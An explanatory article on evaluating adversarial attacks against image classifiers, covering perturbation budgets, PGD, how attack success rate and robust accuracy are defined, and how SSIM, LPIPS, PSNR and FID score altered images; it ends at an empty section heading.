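# Adversarial robustness, attack budgets and image quality: how to read success rates alongside SSIM, LPIPS and FID

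## What does an attack success rate at a given budget measure?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". To test a classifier, researchers change each picture in a set slightly and measure the percentage it now gets wrong, which is called the attack success rate (ASR). The perturbation budget is the limit on how far the attack may change each picture. A success rate means little without its budget, because painting over the whole image would also fool a classifier.

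The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda, which reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduce. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint, static-like pattern to the original photograph, and GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google, labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel value by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, and people cannot tell the two photographs apart.

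Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and a classifier takes weighted sums of them. If every number shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the sum, a sum over n numbers with weights of average size m grows by ε × m × n. This can be a large change because n is large. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, so the attacker has to compute the pattern from a model.

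### The size of a change

Write x for the list of numbers that makes up the original image and δ for the list of changes, so that the attacked image is x + δ. A norm turns δ into a single number for its size. Two norms dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change it makes to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget ε is the maximum allowed value of the chosen norm, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack may alter every pixel, provided that no value changes by more than ε.

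Budgets are often written as fractions of 255 because an 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most software then divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, which makes one step 1/255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value move up or down by up to eight steps. Some papers skip the division and write the same budget as ε = 8. The panda's ε of 0.007 is also one step, but it is larger than 1/255 (about 0.004) because GoogLeNet converts its pixels to a different range. Readers therefore need to know both the norm and the scale to interpret an ε.

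*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, provides the usual reference points. It fixes ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures do not convert into each other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can also produce very different pictures, since it could move every value by a little over two steps of 1/255 or move only one value by 127 steps.

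### How an attack spends the budget

A classifier's loss, L, is a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training pushes it down, and an attacker wants it up. With θ for the model's internal parameters and y for the correct label, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

with the extra condition that x + δ is still a valid image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so attacks search for a good answer. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test. (The name is a little misleading, as the attack climbs the loss.) Take their CIFAR-10 settings, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale, and follow two pixel values, one originally at 100 and the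 other at 250.

1. Start. The attack begins at a random point inside the budget. Say the first value starts at 107 and the second at 254.
2. Gradient step. The attack computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves every value by 2 in the harmful direction. If that direction is up for both, they are now at 109 and 256.
3. Projection. The first value may lie anywhere from 92 to 108, so 109 is over budget and goes back to 108. The second may lie between 242 and 258, so 256 can stay.
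4. Clipping. No image file can hold a 256, so the second value drops to 255.

The attack then repeats the last three steps, continuing from the current image each time. For an ℓ2 budget, if δ is longer than ε, the projection shrinks all the changes by the same factor so that the length of δ is ε.

With the same perturbation budget, an attack that takes more steps can succeed more often. Mądry and colleagues hardened a network by training it on attacked images, and it labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With ε set to 8 for every attack, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A separate allowance, called the query budget, limits the number of steps an attack may take or the number of times it may query the model.

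Three more terms describe what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one model to compute the altered image and then tries it on another. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

### Counting the successes

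The common way to compute ASR leaves out images that the model already got wrong before anyone touched them:

ASR = (images correct before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ (images correct before the attack)

*SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, gives the same fraction under another name, the fooling rate. Robust accuracy looks at the matter from the defender's side and divides by everything:

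robust accuracy = (images still correct under attack) ÷ (all test images)

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly before an attack and 45 afterwards, the attack has flipped 45 of the 90 correct labels, so ASR is 50% and robust accuracy is 45%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives robust accuracy as clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), which here is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. A model can therefore have low robust accuracy because attacks easily flip its answers or because it was already inaccurate without an attack, and ASR separates these two causes.

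Papers define the fraction differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR as the share of all images that are misclassified within the budget. In the example, that gives 55%, because the ten original mistakes count as successes. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) also divides by all images, but counts every image whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. That gives at least 45%, and up to 55% if the attack also moves the ten mistaken images from one wrong label to another. The same experiment can therefore be correctly reported as 45%, 50% or 55%, and a reader who doesn't check the definition may mistake the gap for a difference between attacks.

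Calculating ASR from two published accuracies is also risky, because an attack sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. The product rule above is exact only because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only correctly labelled images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across 36 models and 19 attacks, estimating ASR from the drop in accuracy gave values that were 3.09 percentage points too low on average. That error is smaller than most others in this field, but large enough to reorder a close ranking.

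Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every possible change within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this is intractable in general, so any real attack gives only an upper bound. A reported robust accuracy of 45% therefore means at most 45%, and an ASR of 50% means that at least half of the correct answers can be flipped. A weak or faulty attack makes a vulnerable model look robust. Cinà and colleagues scored attack implementations by how close each came to the best result that any known attack had achieved across a range of budgets. APGD, a well-regarded attack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, although both nominally implemented the same algorithm.

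The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. Mądry and colleagues tested their hardened network, which had 87.3% accuracy with no attack, against seven-step PGD at a fixed ε. Accuracy fell to 50.0% under the white-box attack, to 64.2% when the images were computed on a separately trained copy of the network, and to 86.0% when they were computed on a copy trained only on clean pictures. If we ignore the few misclassified images that an attack accidentally corrects, these figures correspond to success rates of about 43%, 26% and 1.5%. An ASR at a given budget therefore describes a particular attack, with a particular level of knowledge and amount of computation, against a particular model on a particular set of images. Changing ε also changes the ASR, so some papers plot a robustness curve, which shows robust accuracy against the budget, instead of reporting a single figure.

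### What a small budget is supposed to secure

Researchers limit ‖δ‖ as a way to keep the attacked picture acceptable. "Acceptable" can refer to three different properties, which papers often don't distinguish.

Fidelity is how close the attacked image is to its clean original. It can be measured without human judges, and a norm is a crude measure of it. Imperceptibility means that, under stated viewing conditions, people cannot tell that the image has been altered. Label validity means that people would still give the attacked image its original label.

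*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction between attackers who must leave no visible trace and attackers who need only preserve the content. Its example of the second kind is someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop the video or film it off a television screen. Fidelity is poor and every viewer can see the alteration, but it is still recognizably the same match, and the viewers are on the attacker's side. The paper also separates changes that nobody could detect next to the original from inputs that merely look unsuspicious on their own. A slightly darkened photograph looks unsuspicious on its own but may well look different next to the original, so a claim that a change is "imperceptible" needs to state the viewing conditions.

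Researchers who set a norm limit assume, rather than verify, that the true label stays the same and that the change is imperceptible. Croce and colleagues say that they use values of ε from earlier work, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a solid grey rectangle, which has no correct label. Researchers sometimes check imperceptibility by asking people. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes a panel of six US election security experts who looked at physical adversarial examples and chose 16/255 by majority vote as an imperceptible ℓ∞ budget, which is twice the CIFAR-10 standard and four times the ImageNet one. A vote by six specialists on one kind of material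 cannot settle whether that budget is imperceptible for photographs on a screen.

Budgets also differ widely between papers. Djilani and colleagues tabulated the experiments behind ten theories of why attacks transfer between models. Three used ℓ∞ budgets, of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and most of the rest used ℓ2 budgets of up to 15. Two attacks can both have a 50% success rate even though one, at 16/255, was allowed to change each pixel eight times as much as the other, at 2/255.

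Matching the budgets does not fully solve this, because ε is only an upper limit and attacks use different amounts of it. One may change nearly every pixel by the full ε, while another may change a few regions or stop as soon as the label flips. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that handle both images and text, tested this directly. Ten people each saw 40 attacked images, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Despite the equal budgets, they picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack and only about 30% of those from each of two others. Since everyone had to pick exactly half, these percentages rank the attacks against one another but do not show how many images people would spot unprompted.

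Two papers can report the same attack success rate at the same ε even if one paper's images look untouched and the other's are covered in visible static. Many papers therefore also report image-quality scores, most often SSIM, LPIPS and FID.

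## How do SSIM, LPIPS and FID score a changed image?

SSIM and LPIPS compare an attacked image with its clean original and give one score per pair. FID compares the distributions of two sets of images. SSIM is 1 for identical images and falls as the differences grow, while LPIPS and FID start at 0 and rise.

Many papers also report PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is the ℓ2 norm in another form. To compute it, measure the changes on the 0–255 scale and average their squares, which gives the mean squared error (MSE). Then:

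PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

The result is in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. PSNR depends on how large the changes are but not on what they look like. Wang, Bovik and colleagues show this in *The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment* with five altered copies of one portrait. All five have an MSE of 142 or 144, so their PSNR is about 26.6 dB, yet their quality differs greatly. SSIM is 0.988 for a uniform shift in brightness, 0.913 for altered contrast, 0.840 for scattered specks, 0.694 for blur and 0.662 for heavy JPEG compression.

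### SSIM

SSIM stands for structural similarity. Wang and colleagues published it in 2004, and engineers use it mostly to check compressed pictures and video. The standard calculation compares the two images one small window at a time:

1. Convert both images to greyscale.
2. Place an 11-by-11-pixel window at the same position in each.
3. Compute the mean brightness inside the window (μ for the original, μ′ for the attacked image), the two variances (σ² and σ′²) and the covariance between the two windows (cov). Pixels near the centre count for more, under a bell-shaped Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels.
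4. Combine these five numbers into a score for the window.
5. Move the window by one pixel, repeat, and average the scores over all positions.

The score in step 4 is:

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) × (2cov + C₂)] ÷ [(μ² + μ′² + C₁) × (σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

The terms with μ compare brightness, and their ratio is 1 when the two means are equal. The terms with σ and cov compare contrast and pattern. Covariance is high when the same pixels are bright in both windows, and negative when bright pixels have turned dark and dark ones bright, so SSIM can fall below zero. The constants C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)², where L is the range of the pixel values, keep the ratios stable in dark or flat areas, where the denominators would otherwise be close to zero. With L = 255, they are about 6.5 and 58.5.

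The same perturbation can produce very different scores in different parts of a picture. Suppose an attack raises half the pixels in a window by 8 and lowers the other half by 8, in a pattern unrelated to the picture underneath. The mean and the covariance with the original stay the same, but the variance grows by 8² = 64, so the score becomes:

SSIM = (2σ² + 58.5) ÷ (2σ² + 64 + 58.5)

This gives 0.51 in a patch of smooth sky with σ = 2 and 0.98 in a patch of grass with σ = 40. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, connect this behaviour to masking, the tendency of busy texture to hide small changes from the eye. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore have different SSIM scores simply because one puts more of its changes into textured areas.

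Brightness works in a similar way, sometimes with odd results. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) compares plain grey images that differ by two steps out of 255, which is hard to see at any brightness. By the formula, a grey of 128 against a grey of 130 scores above 0.999, but pure black against a grey of 2 scores only 0.62. A faint perturbation can therefore lower SSIM much more in a night scene than in a daylight one.

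Greyscale conversion causes the opposite error. Many different colours have the same grey value, so an attack can change a colour visibly and barely affect SSIM. *Understanding SSIM* demonstrates this by reducing the red, green or blue in flat patches of colour until the score drops to about 0.99. That score normally indicates indistinguishable images, but the colour differences are easy to see. Greyscale SSIM is therefore poor evidence about attacks that recolour an image.

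### Settings that change an SSIM score

An SSIM score depends on the software that computed it. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared the common implementations, and these five show the range:

| Software | Window | Shrinks large images first? | At the image border |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 8×8, equal weights, moves 4 pixels at a time | No | Uses only complete windows |
| libvmaf | 11×11 Gaussian | Yes | Uses only complete windows |
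| scikit-image | Equal weights or Gaussian | No | Mirrors the image |
| scikit-video | Chosen by the user | Yes | Pads with zeros |
| TensorFlow | Gaussian | No | Uses only complete windows |

Different implementations of SSIM usually give slightly different scores for the same content. Even so, on one database of 3,000 distorted pictures, the rank correlation between SSIM and human ratings ranged from 0.605 to 0.755 depending on the implementation. Slight differences also matter in attack papers, where the scores of competing methods often differ by a few hundredths.

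Shrinking the image can matter much more. Wang and colleagues recommend reducing an image by a factor of F = max(1, round(N ÷ 256)) before computing SSIM, where N is its height or width in pixels. A 224-pixel image stays the same size, but a 512-pixel image shrinks by half, with each 2-by-2 block replaced by its average. If a perturbation adds 8 and subtracts 8 in a checkerboard pattern, each block has two raised pixels and two lowered ones, so its average is unchanged and SSIM is exactly 1. Without shrinking, the same perturbation would lower the score, by a lot in smooth areas. Lin Zhang, in *Evaluation of SSIM*, lists skipping this step as one reason researchers report different SSIM results on the same data.

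An 11-by-11 SSIM window spans a third of the width of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image but covers only a small detail of a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph. An SSIM of 0.95 therefore does not mean the same thing on both datasets.

Programs also differ in how they handle colour. Some convert the image to greyscale, and others average the scores of the red, green and blue channels. FFmpeg separates brightness from colour, then gives brightness a weight of 0.8 and each of the two colour channels 0.1. The choice of method has little effect on the score for grey static but a large effect on the score for a change of hue.

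The most damaging mistake is leaving L at 255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, where L must be 1. C₁ and C₂ are then much larger than the images' means and variances, so every pair of images gets a high score. An all-black image compared with an all-white one should score 0.0001, but with L at 255 it scores 0.87.

### LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares what a neural network computes from the two images rather than their pixels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) built it on networks that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. Each layer of such a network outputs a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers called features, one per channel. A channel responds to a particular kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of fur.

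The formula is:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 ÷ HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (f̂ₗᵢⱼ − f̂′ₗᵢⱼ)‖₂²

Here x is the original image, x′ is the attacked one, and l numbers the layers, each with a grid of height Hₗ and width Wₗ. The list f̂ₗᵢⱼ holds the original's features at row i and column j, scaled to length 1, and f̂′ₗᵢⱼ holds the same for the attacked image. wₗ holds one weight per channel, and ⊙ multiplies each difference by its channel's weight. The formula subtracts the two lists, weights the differences, squares them and adds them up, averages over all positions in the grid, and then sums over the layers.

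Suppose there is one layer, one position and two channels, and the original image has features (3, 4) while the attacked image has (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so scaling them to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, which both square to 0.04. With both weights at 1, the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second weight is 0, the distance is 0.04. An attacked image with features (6, 8) would have a distance of 0, because scaling removes any change in overall strength.

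The LPIPS weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues distorted patches of 64 by 64 pixels in two different ways each and asked people online which version was closer to the original. Each answer took about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, colour shifts, small warps and flaws typical of image-processing networks. The training set held about 151,000 such triplets, each judged twice.

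To fit the weights, the researchers computed the distance from the original to each distorted version, d₀ and d₁. A small extra network, G, turned the two distances into a predicted probability that a person would choose a given version. Write h for the actual answer: 1 if people chose that version, 0 if they chose the other and 0.5 if the two judges disagreed. Training adjusted the weights and G to reduce this loss:

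−h log G(d₀, d₁) − (1 − h) log(1 − G(d₀, d₁))

Training lowers a channel's weight if people consistently disregard the changes that the channel responds to. After every step, the researchers reset any negative weight to 0, since a larger difference in one feature should never make two images count as closer. In the version built on AlexNet, an early image classifier, 79.7% of the first layer's weights ended at 0, compared with 27.7% of the fifth layer's. The usual LPIPS learns only these weights and keeps the classifier fixed, though Zhang and colleagues also tried retraining the whole network on people's judgments.

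The first thing to check in a reported LPIPS score is the backbone, the classifier used to compute it. LPIPS has standard versions for AlexNet, the larger VGG and the compact SqueezeNet. Each has its own channels and separately fitted weights (1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG), so an LPIPS of 0.1 with AlexNet is not the same distance as 0.1 with VGG. The backbone deserves extra attention in attack research because attacks work by changing a classifier's features. If a researcher computes an attack on a VGG classifier and then measures it with VGG-based LPIPS, the score may partly reflect how well the attack worked on VGG rather than how different the picture looks.

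Some papers report a "VGG feature distance" or "perceptual loss" instead of LPIPS. According to *E-LPIPS* (2019), which builds a variant of LPIPS, these older distances differ from LPIPS only in minor details, but they lack its fitted weights, so the numbers are not interchangeable.

Image size also affects the LPIPS score. A fixed filter in the network covers a larger share of a small picture, and enlarging an image before scoring changes which patterns the filters respond to. Most users run the whole image through the network at once, but some researchers cut it up first. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Texture Transfer for Single Image Super-resolution* (2018), a study of image enlargement, cropped each picture, divided it into 64-by-64 patches to match LPIPS's training data, and averaged the scores. As with L in SSIM, users can also get the pixel range wrong. The standard software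 expects values from −1 to 1, and supplying values from 0 to 1 halves the contrast of both images without any warning.

### FID

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) comes from research on image generators, programs that produce new pictures. A generated face has no original to compare it with, so Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, compared the generated pictures as a group with real ones. The steps are:

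1. Run every image in both sets through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the 2,048 features at its last pooling layer, close to the output.
2. For each set, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance between every pair of features.
3. Treat each set as a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, with that mean and covariance.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians.

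The formula is:

FID = ‖m − m′‖₂² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

m and m′ are the lists of feature means for the two sets, and C and C′ are the tables of covariances (unrelated to the constants in SSIM). Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. The right-hand side is the square of the Fréchet distance, and this squared value is what papers report as FID.

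With a single feature, the covariance table is just the variance, and the formula reduces to (m − m′)² + (σ − σ′)². Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the clean images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in the attacked ones. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1 and the spreads contribute 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, so FID is 2.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID on a large collection of celebrity photographs damaged with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and specks. They also replaced some of the faces with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with every kind of damage, but the damage was far heavier than a typical adversarial perturbation. The mildest noise setting blended 25% pure noise into each picture, which can change a pixel value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The experiment therefore doesn't show that FID responds reliably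 to changes as small as that budget allows.

### Individual images and shifted images

FID gives no information about any single image. Suppose an "attack" shuffled the pictures in a test set so that each was replaced by a different one. SSIM and LPIPS would show that every image had changed completely, but FID would be 0 because the set would still contain exactly the same pictures.

FID can also stay low when a few images among many are badly damaged. Suppose it is computed on a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across 1,000 images. If an attack moves one image from 0 to 10, the mean rises to 0.01 and the standard deviation to about 1.05, which gives an FID of roughly 0.0025. Moving all 1,000 images by a barely perceptible 0.05 would give the same score. Average SSIM and LPIPS can hide a ruined image too, but a researcher can look up the worst individual scores, which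 FID doesn't provide.

SSIM and LPIPS compare two images position by position, so they count a shift or rotation as damage even if nobody would mind it. In an extreme case, moving a fine checkerboard one pixel sideways swaps its black and white squares. *Understanding SSIM* calculates a score of −0.9964 for such an inverted pair, nearly the lowest possible, although the two images may look identical at a normal viewing distance. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM was never designed for geometric distortion. LPIPS is less sensitive to small movements, because its networks pool neighbouring positions and its training data included shifted and warped patches, but it still rises as the picture moves. FID may hardly change if every photograph in a set moves by a pixel, since Inception's last pooling layer averages over the whole picture.

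This makes FID a natural choice for attacks that generate new pictures with no original. For an attack that alters existing photographs, FID measures how closely the overall statistics of the attacked set match those of the reference set, not how faithful each altered photograph is to its original.

### Reference sets, resizing and sample size

The FID of a set of attacked images depends on whether the researcher compares them with their clean originals, with other images from the same dataset, or with the whole training set. It also varies by dataset. One generator design that Heusel and colleagues trained reached an FID of 12.5 on celebrity faces and 36.9 on CIFAR-10. There is no general threshold below which an FID is "good".

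Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so software has to enlarge a CIFAR-10 picture more than nine times in each direction and shrink most photographs. Shrinking an image without smoothing it leaves jagged edges, which change the features. But smoothing can average away some of a fine adversarial pattern before Inception processes the image. If a paper resizes the clean and attacked sets differently, part of its FID comes from the resizing rather than the attack.

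The largest problem with FID is sample size. Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with an entire training set, but attack papers often use about 1,000 images because attacks are slow to compute. The covariance matrix for FID's 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 1,000 images provide only 2,048,000 feature values from which to estimate them.

FID is biased when it is computed from too few images. Its average over many small samples is usually higher than the value an unlimited sample would give. An idealised case with 2,048 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, shows why. The reference set is so large that its mean and covariance are exact, and the second set comes from the same population, so the true FID is 0.

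- With 1,000 images in the second set, chance errors in the feature means add about 2,048 ÷ 1,000, or 2. The covariance adds far more. A set of 1,000 images can vary around its mean in at most 999 independent directions, so the estimated variance in the other 1,049 is zero when it should be 1. Each of those directions adds (1 − 0)² = 1, and FID comes out above 1,049.
- With 50,000 images, the estimate has some variance in every direction, and FID averages about 21.

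Real Inception features overlap heavily, and most of their variance lies in far fewer directions, so the actual inflation is much smaller than 1,049. The cause is the same, however, so an FID from 1,000 images is not comparable with one from 50,000. Subtracting a standard correction would not fix this, because the bias depends on the covariance of the images, which an attack can alter. The FIDs of two attacks may therefore be biased by different amounts even when both are tested on the same number of images.

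The bias is smaller when the reference set consists of the attacked images' own originals, because both sets then share most of the same sampling error. An attack that changes nothing scores exactly 0, even with ten images. But the errors do not cancel completely. If an attack shifts each image's features in a random direction, the true means stay the same, but the shifts in a sample of n images leave a small average difference. This difference adds to FID and shrinks as n grows.

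When the reference is a separate set, researchers can check how much of the FID comes from the attack by scoring an equal number of clean images against the same set. If 1,000 clean images have an FID of 40 and their attacked versions have 43, the attack did not cause most of the 43. Researchers can also compute FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample, since the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n once the sample size n is large.

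## Why does a larger budget raise the success rate and lower fidelity?

Raising ε gives an attacker more perturbations to choose from, so the success rate tends to rise. Fidelity tends to fall because an attack at a fixed ε usually changes every image by close to the full amount, even if a much smaller change would have flipped the label.

### Larger budgets include smaller ones

Any perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 4 steps also changes none by more than 8, so a perturbation that flips a label at ε = 4 is also allowed at ε = 8. A perfect attack, which would find a successful perturbation whenever one existed, would therefore never have a lower success rate at a larger budget. Its rate might stay the same, for instance if it was already 100%.

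Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the success rate never drops as ε grows, because a drop probably means the attack is flawed. At very large budgets, the model should do no better than random guessing. They note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2, or 51 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. If a model still appears accurate at that budget, the attack is probably broken.

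Real attacks search imperfectly, so their success rates sometimes fall as the budget grows. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on detectors, programs that try to tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs. It scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random AI-generated picture as more likely to be artificial than a random real one. Its ASR is the percentage by which an attack lowers the AUROC, not the share of images whose classification flips. In a white-box attack on one detector, PGD had an ASR of 93.7% at 16/255 but only 91.6% at 32/255. An attacker with the larger budget could have reused the 16/255 images and kept the 93.7%, so the drop came from the search, not the detector's strength.

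A badly chosen step size can weaken the search. To tune theirs, Eddoubi and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on six detectors at a time and tested the resulting images on a seventh. At 8/255 (about 0.031), steps of 0.01 gave an average ASR of 64.8%, while steps of 0.05 gave 40.1%. A step of 0.05 exceeds the whole budget, so the search is very coarse. At 16/255, steps of 0.03 did best, with 78.7% against 69.8% for steps of 0.01. Steps can also be too small to use the full budget. Ten steps of 0.01 change a pixel value by at most 0.1, which is less than 32/255 (0.125). A researcher who raises ε without adjusting the step size may therefore underestimate what the larger budget allows.

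PGD can also miss a success because it maximises the loss, and a high loss does not guarantee a wrong answer. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, with ten possible labels and a budget of 8/255, in which the altered copy of an image that fooled the classifier had a lower loss than one that did not. In the failed copy, the correct label had a probability of 30.25%, for a loss of 1.196, and the most likely wrong label had only 20.24%. In the successful copy, the correct label had a higher probability of 34.74%, for a loss of 1.057, but a wrong label had 57.45%.

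A larger budget is even less guaranteed to raise the success rate of a transfer attack. A perturbation that fools the target model is still available at the larger budget, but the attacker searches for perturbations that fool a different model and may miss it.

### Why attacks use the whole allowance

For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly a weighted sum of the changes:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

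Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ = +ε if gᵢ is positive, and when δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. Moving a value by half of ε would add only half as much to the loss. The attacker's objective has no penalty for larger changes, so the best solution to this simplified problem moves every value with a nonzero gradient to its limit.

Attacks on real networks, which are not linear, behave in much the same way. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD to convergence against a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8. Most pixel values ended at the limit, and the same happened on ImageNet. *GreedyPixel* (2025) examined 1,000 images made by AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks, and found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε. *Square Attack* (2019), which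 uses random search instead of gradients, by design moves each value to one of its two limits, or to the end of the valid pixel range if that comes first.

The standard form of PGD also runs for a fixed number of steps, even if the label flips earlier. Suppose changing pixel values by 1 would flip one image's label, while another image needs a change of 7. At ε = 8, PGD will typically push the change in most pixel values towards 8 in both images. The budget therefore determines how much the first image is distorted, even though a much smaller change would have flipped its label.

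### The cost in PSNR

If every value moves by exactly ε steps on the 0–255 scale, every squared change is ε², and so is their average, the MSE. The PSNR formula becomes:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ ε²) = 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ ε)

This gives 36.1 dB at ε = 4, 30.1 dB at 8, 24.0 dB at 16 and 18.0 dB at 32. Each doubling of ε lowers the value by 6.0 dB.

These figures are the lowest PSNR that an ℓ∞ attack can produce at each budget, since no pixel value may change by more than ε. Real attacks give a somewhat higher PSNR because some values change by less than ε and others are clipped at the end of the pixel range. If 70% of the values change by the full ε and the rest do not change, the MSE is 0.7ε² and PSNR is about 1.5 dB higher than the minimum.

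Measurements fit this range. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average PSNRs of 25.57 to 28.61 dB for seven transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at 16/255, where the minimum is 24.0 dB. By the PSNR formula, the two ends of that range correspond to typical changes of about 13.4 and 9.5 steps out of the permitted 16. Even the mildest attack, plain PGD with ten iterations, used more than half of its allowance.

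### The cost in SSIM

Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on the picture as well as on ε. The earlier example, in which half the pixels in a window rose by 8 and the other half fell by 8, works for any budget. For a window whose pixel values have a standard deviation of σ, replacing 8² with ε² gives:

SSIM ≈ (2σ² + 58.5) ÷ (2σ² + ε² + 58.5)

The 58.5 is the constant C₂ for 8-bit images. The table compares a textured patch (σ = 20) with a smooth one (σ = 5).

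| ε (steps of 1/255) | Lowest possible PSNR | SSIM, textured patch | SSIM, smooth patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.1 dB | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 18.0 dB | 0.46 | 0.10 |

SSIM drops to one half when ε² = 2σ² + 58.5, which happens at about 29 steps in the textured patch and about 10 in the smooth one. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 therefore lowers SSIM by 0.16 in the textured patch and by 0.33 in the smooth one.

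The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

- **Every value moves by the full ε.** Smaller changes give higher scores.
- **The average brightness of the window does not change.** *Structural Similarity Index SSIMplified* (2015) treats the effect of added noise on SSIM's brightness term as negligible. An attack could instead raise a whole window by 8 steps. PSNR would still be 30.1 dB, but a mid-grey window would have an SSIM of 0.998, because its pattern would be intact.
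- **The perturbation is unrelated to the picture.** If it strengthens the existing pattern of light and dark, SSIM is higher than the formula predicts. If it works against that pattern, SSIM is lower.
- **Red, green and blue move together.** If their signs are independent, they partly cancel in the greyscale image. With the usual greyscale weights, only about 45% of the added variance remains, and the smooth patch at ε = 16 scores 0.49 instead of 0.30.
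- **The software does not shrink the image first.** Shrinking averages away some of the noise.

LPIPS has no comparable formula, because the score depends on how a trained network responds to the particular pattern.

### What happens to real images

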